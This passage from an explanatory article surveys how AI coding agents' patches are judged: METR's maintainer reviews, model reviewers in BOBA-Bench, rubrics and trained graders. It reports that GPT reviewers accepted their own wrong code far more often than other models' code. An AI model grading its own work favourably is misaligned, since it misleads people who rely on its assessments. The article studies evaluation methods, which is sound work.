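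The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and either accepted them or requested changes. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, and METR asked them not to object if a patch lacked new tests. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. This matters because people seem to judge AI-written code more harshly. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents considered refactors by an AI and by a human that had passed the same automated checks. Of those who rated the two differently, 146 were less willing to accept the AI's refactor without further explanation and 21 were more willing.

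Maintainers also disagree with past decisions of their own projects. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

**corrected acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68**

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the corrected rate is 50%. To get this, we invert the score formula, treating the maintainers as a grader that rejects 32% of good patches (r = 32%) and never accepts a bad one (a = 0).

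Test scores exceeded acceptance rates by an average of 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the correction. The correction uses only 47 human patches, whose true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the gap could be between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have accepted some human patches because they recognised them, which would make the corrected gap too large. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

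### Wrong code and unwelcome code

Maintainers who rejected a patch gave as their main reason that it didn't resolve the issue correctly, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Only the first two reasons mean that the tests missed an error, because a poor-quality patch can still behave correctly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The 24 points therefore include both wrong code that passed the tests and code rejected mainly for its quality.

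Some rejected patches were nearly good enough. When METR counted a patch as accepted if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

The maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. That seems low, given that Aggarwal and Hu flagged overspecified tests in 23% of the benchmark's tasks. But an overspecified test rejects only some correct patches, and many of the 31 were probably wrong anyway. METR also didn't choose the patches at random.

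Test scores and maintainers ranked the models differently. For each model, METR estimated how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at it:

| Model | Success means passing the tests | Success means the maintainer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
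| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second when scored by the tests but tied for last when scored by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. METR also found that GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models, so the tests may have ranked GPT-5 fairly on correctness.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Newer models might also do better.

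### Models as reviewers

Maintainers are scarce, so a benchmark might use a language model to review patches instead. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether models can do this. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation and builds on the code it left from earlier requests. Hidden project tests grade every step, but the agent never learns the result.

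The ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains of 20 requests. Most of this gap is to be expected, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would get through all 20 without a failure only 36% of the time. In the chains, 39% of attempts had no failure along the way, and the 51% also includes attempts in which the agent had repaired its failures by the end. When agents were given the same request with different starting code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often with code that contained an undetected mistake than with the developers' code. This is better evidence that undetected mistakes do damage than the gap between 95% and 51%.

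The mistakes went undetected because agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, and those tests barely reduced the chance of an error. To see whether a separate reviewer would help, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct one by the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, and they could write and run tests as they did so. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The table shows four of the reviewers, with J standing for 1 − r − a, as before:

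| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted (a) | Correct code rejected (r) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Even with the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, a true gap of 40 points between two models would shrink to 6.

The three GPT reviewers also accepted their own implementations much more often than other models', whether or not the code was correct. They accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but 37–52% of other models', and rejected 14–34% of their own correct ones but 45–61% of other models'. Suppose two models each solve 60% of tasks and one of them reviews both. With rates in the middle of these ranges, the reviewer would score about 76% and the other model about 46%.

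The reviewers' tests were no more accurate than their verdicts. Depending on the model, a reviewer's verdicts were right about both implementations in 4–19% of pairs, while the tests it wrote during the review were right about both in 2–13%. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the description alone, and only 30–56% of their test suites accepted the developers' correct code. These suites were used without first removing the tests that failed on a reference solution, as benchmark makers normally do.

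The 53% probably understates how well models review ordinary code. Every wrong implementation in the sample had passed its author's checks, so the obvious mistakes were gone. The labels may also contain errors. Language models wrote the task descriptions from the hidden tests, and in early trials Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both failed every attempt at a fifth of the tasks. If some descriptions omit a detail that the tests require, a reviewer who accepted a reasonable solution would have been marked wrong.

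### Reviewing what the project tests missed

Claude Opus 5.5 did considerably better in a study by Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* The study used 90 agent-written Django patches that had all passed SWE-bench Verified's project tests. The researchers labelled the patches using the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS* and then rechecked the labels, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. At high effort, a setting that makes the model do more work before it answers, Opus accepted 25 of the wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the correct ones (6%), so its J was 0.49. At the same setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 27 of the wrong patches and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28.

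A model coder judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and didn't require it for 32. A reviewer who accepted any of those 32 may therefore have been right.

In the recheck, Shen and colleagues relabelled as correct 8 of the 60 patches that the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* had rejected, 7 because the test demanded a detail that the issue left open and 1 because the test was broken. They also found mistakes in 3 of the 30 patches that those tests had accepted. The relabelling came after the reviews, so it could have been biased towards the reviewers, although the researchers had written their rules beforehand and checked every patch.

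Reviewers can also rely on memory. Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines in Django's actual fixes from the issue text alone, not counting lines that appeared in the issue. When its reasoning relied on a remembered fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder patches might explain some of that difference.

### Checklists instead of tests

A reviewer may do better with a rubric, a list of specific criteria with a weight for each. For the shipping function from an earlier section, a rubric might say that an order of exactly 100 ships free (weight 3), that smaller orders pay 5 (weight 2) and that the patch leaves unrelated files alone (weight 1). A model marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is:

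**score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria**

A patch with the `>` bug misses the first criterion and scores 3/6, or 50%.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared rubrics with generated tests on the same patches. Two models each wrote 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each project and wrote either a rubric or a set of tests, without seeing the patches or the project's hidden tests. The researchers then picked the patch with the highest score and checked whether it passed the project tests:

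| How they picked the patch | Qwen3-32B's patches | Qwen3-Coder's patches |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| A model's direct judgement of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics were also cheaper, at $0.29 per task compared with $0.52 for tests. Tests have to run before they can score a patch, and several patches may get the same result. A rubric can give partial credit, which helps to distinguish between those patches. A simple combination of tests and rubrics did better than either alone.

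### Graders trained to predict the result

Another approach is to train a model to predict whether a patch will pass its tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one on records of agents' work, each labelled by whether the resulting patch passed. The model takes the whole record as input, not just the patch, and outputs YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

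One study used a grader to pick the best of 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. With Qwen3-Coder-Max, the chosen patches passed 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.0% and 67.6% for two graders that used generated tests. A single attempt by the same model passed 67.0% of the time, so choosing with generated tests gained at most 0.6 points. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to write a predicted test report, and using these reports to pick from eight attempts raised another agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%.

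Picking the best of several patches is easier than grading one, because the picker only has to rank a good patch first, while a grader must decide what score counts as passing. Shum and colleagues found that two trained graders improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, although one was much worse at separating passing attempts from failing ones. When the researchers used the worse one to reward a model in training, the training collapsed.

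*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics as a measure of individual patches, using 7,291 patches from 15 systems. Within a task, a passing patch scored higher than a failing one about 83% of the time. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 9.4% of the developers' own solutions scored below 50%. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by about 11 points on average. Generated test suites also vary from one generation to the next.

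### When the tests judge their own rivals

All these comparisons of rubrics and trained graders with generated tests use the project tests as the standard of correctness, so they cannot be used to find a grader that is better than the project tests.

Suppose 50 of 100 patches are correct, and the project tests reject 10 of the correct patches and accept 5 of the wrong ones. A perfect reviewer would disagree with the tests on 15 patches, so a study that used the tests as ground truth would report 85% accuracy for the reviewer. It would report 100% for a grader that made exactly the same 15 mistakes as the tests. In django-16667, for example, a rubric that required the string "0-0-0" would agree with the project test and count as accurate, although that string does not appear in the issue.

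*SWE-RM* is especially vulnerable to this problem because its training labels and final results both came from tests. It may have learned what makes a patch correct, what such tests tend to require, or both. Rubrics have a milder form of the problem. Gerek and colleagues used test results to improve the instructions for writing rubrics, and their rubrics were better at recognising passing patches that resembled the developers' fix. The researchers state that their results establish nothing about correctness beyond agreement with tests.

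The patches on which a rubric and the tests disagree are therefore the most informative. In *Agentic Rubrics*, GPT-5 examined patches that had passed the tests but scored below 70% on the rubric. It judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. The other 46% included demands that were too specific or redundant. But GPT-5 had also marked the patches against the rubrics, and it used the project's tests and fix as its guide, so this check is not independent either.

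Human judgement can provide a standard that doesn't depend on tests. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), three technical annotators agreed on 750 verdicts about whether patches met particular requirements. A model that worked through a checklist, with the relevant parts of the patch picked out for it, matched 95.2% of these verdicts, while a model that judged more freely matched 78.0%. The study doesn't compare either method with generated tests.

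METR's patches would suit a comparison of test-based scores with reviewers' judgement, because maintainers have already judged them and given reasons. Researchers could run generated tests, rubrics and trained graders on the same patches and count only the maintainers' objections about behaviour as errors. They would need a second maintainer to judge each patch, because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that had already been merged, which shows that a single maintainer's decision is not fully reliable.
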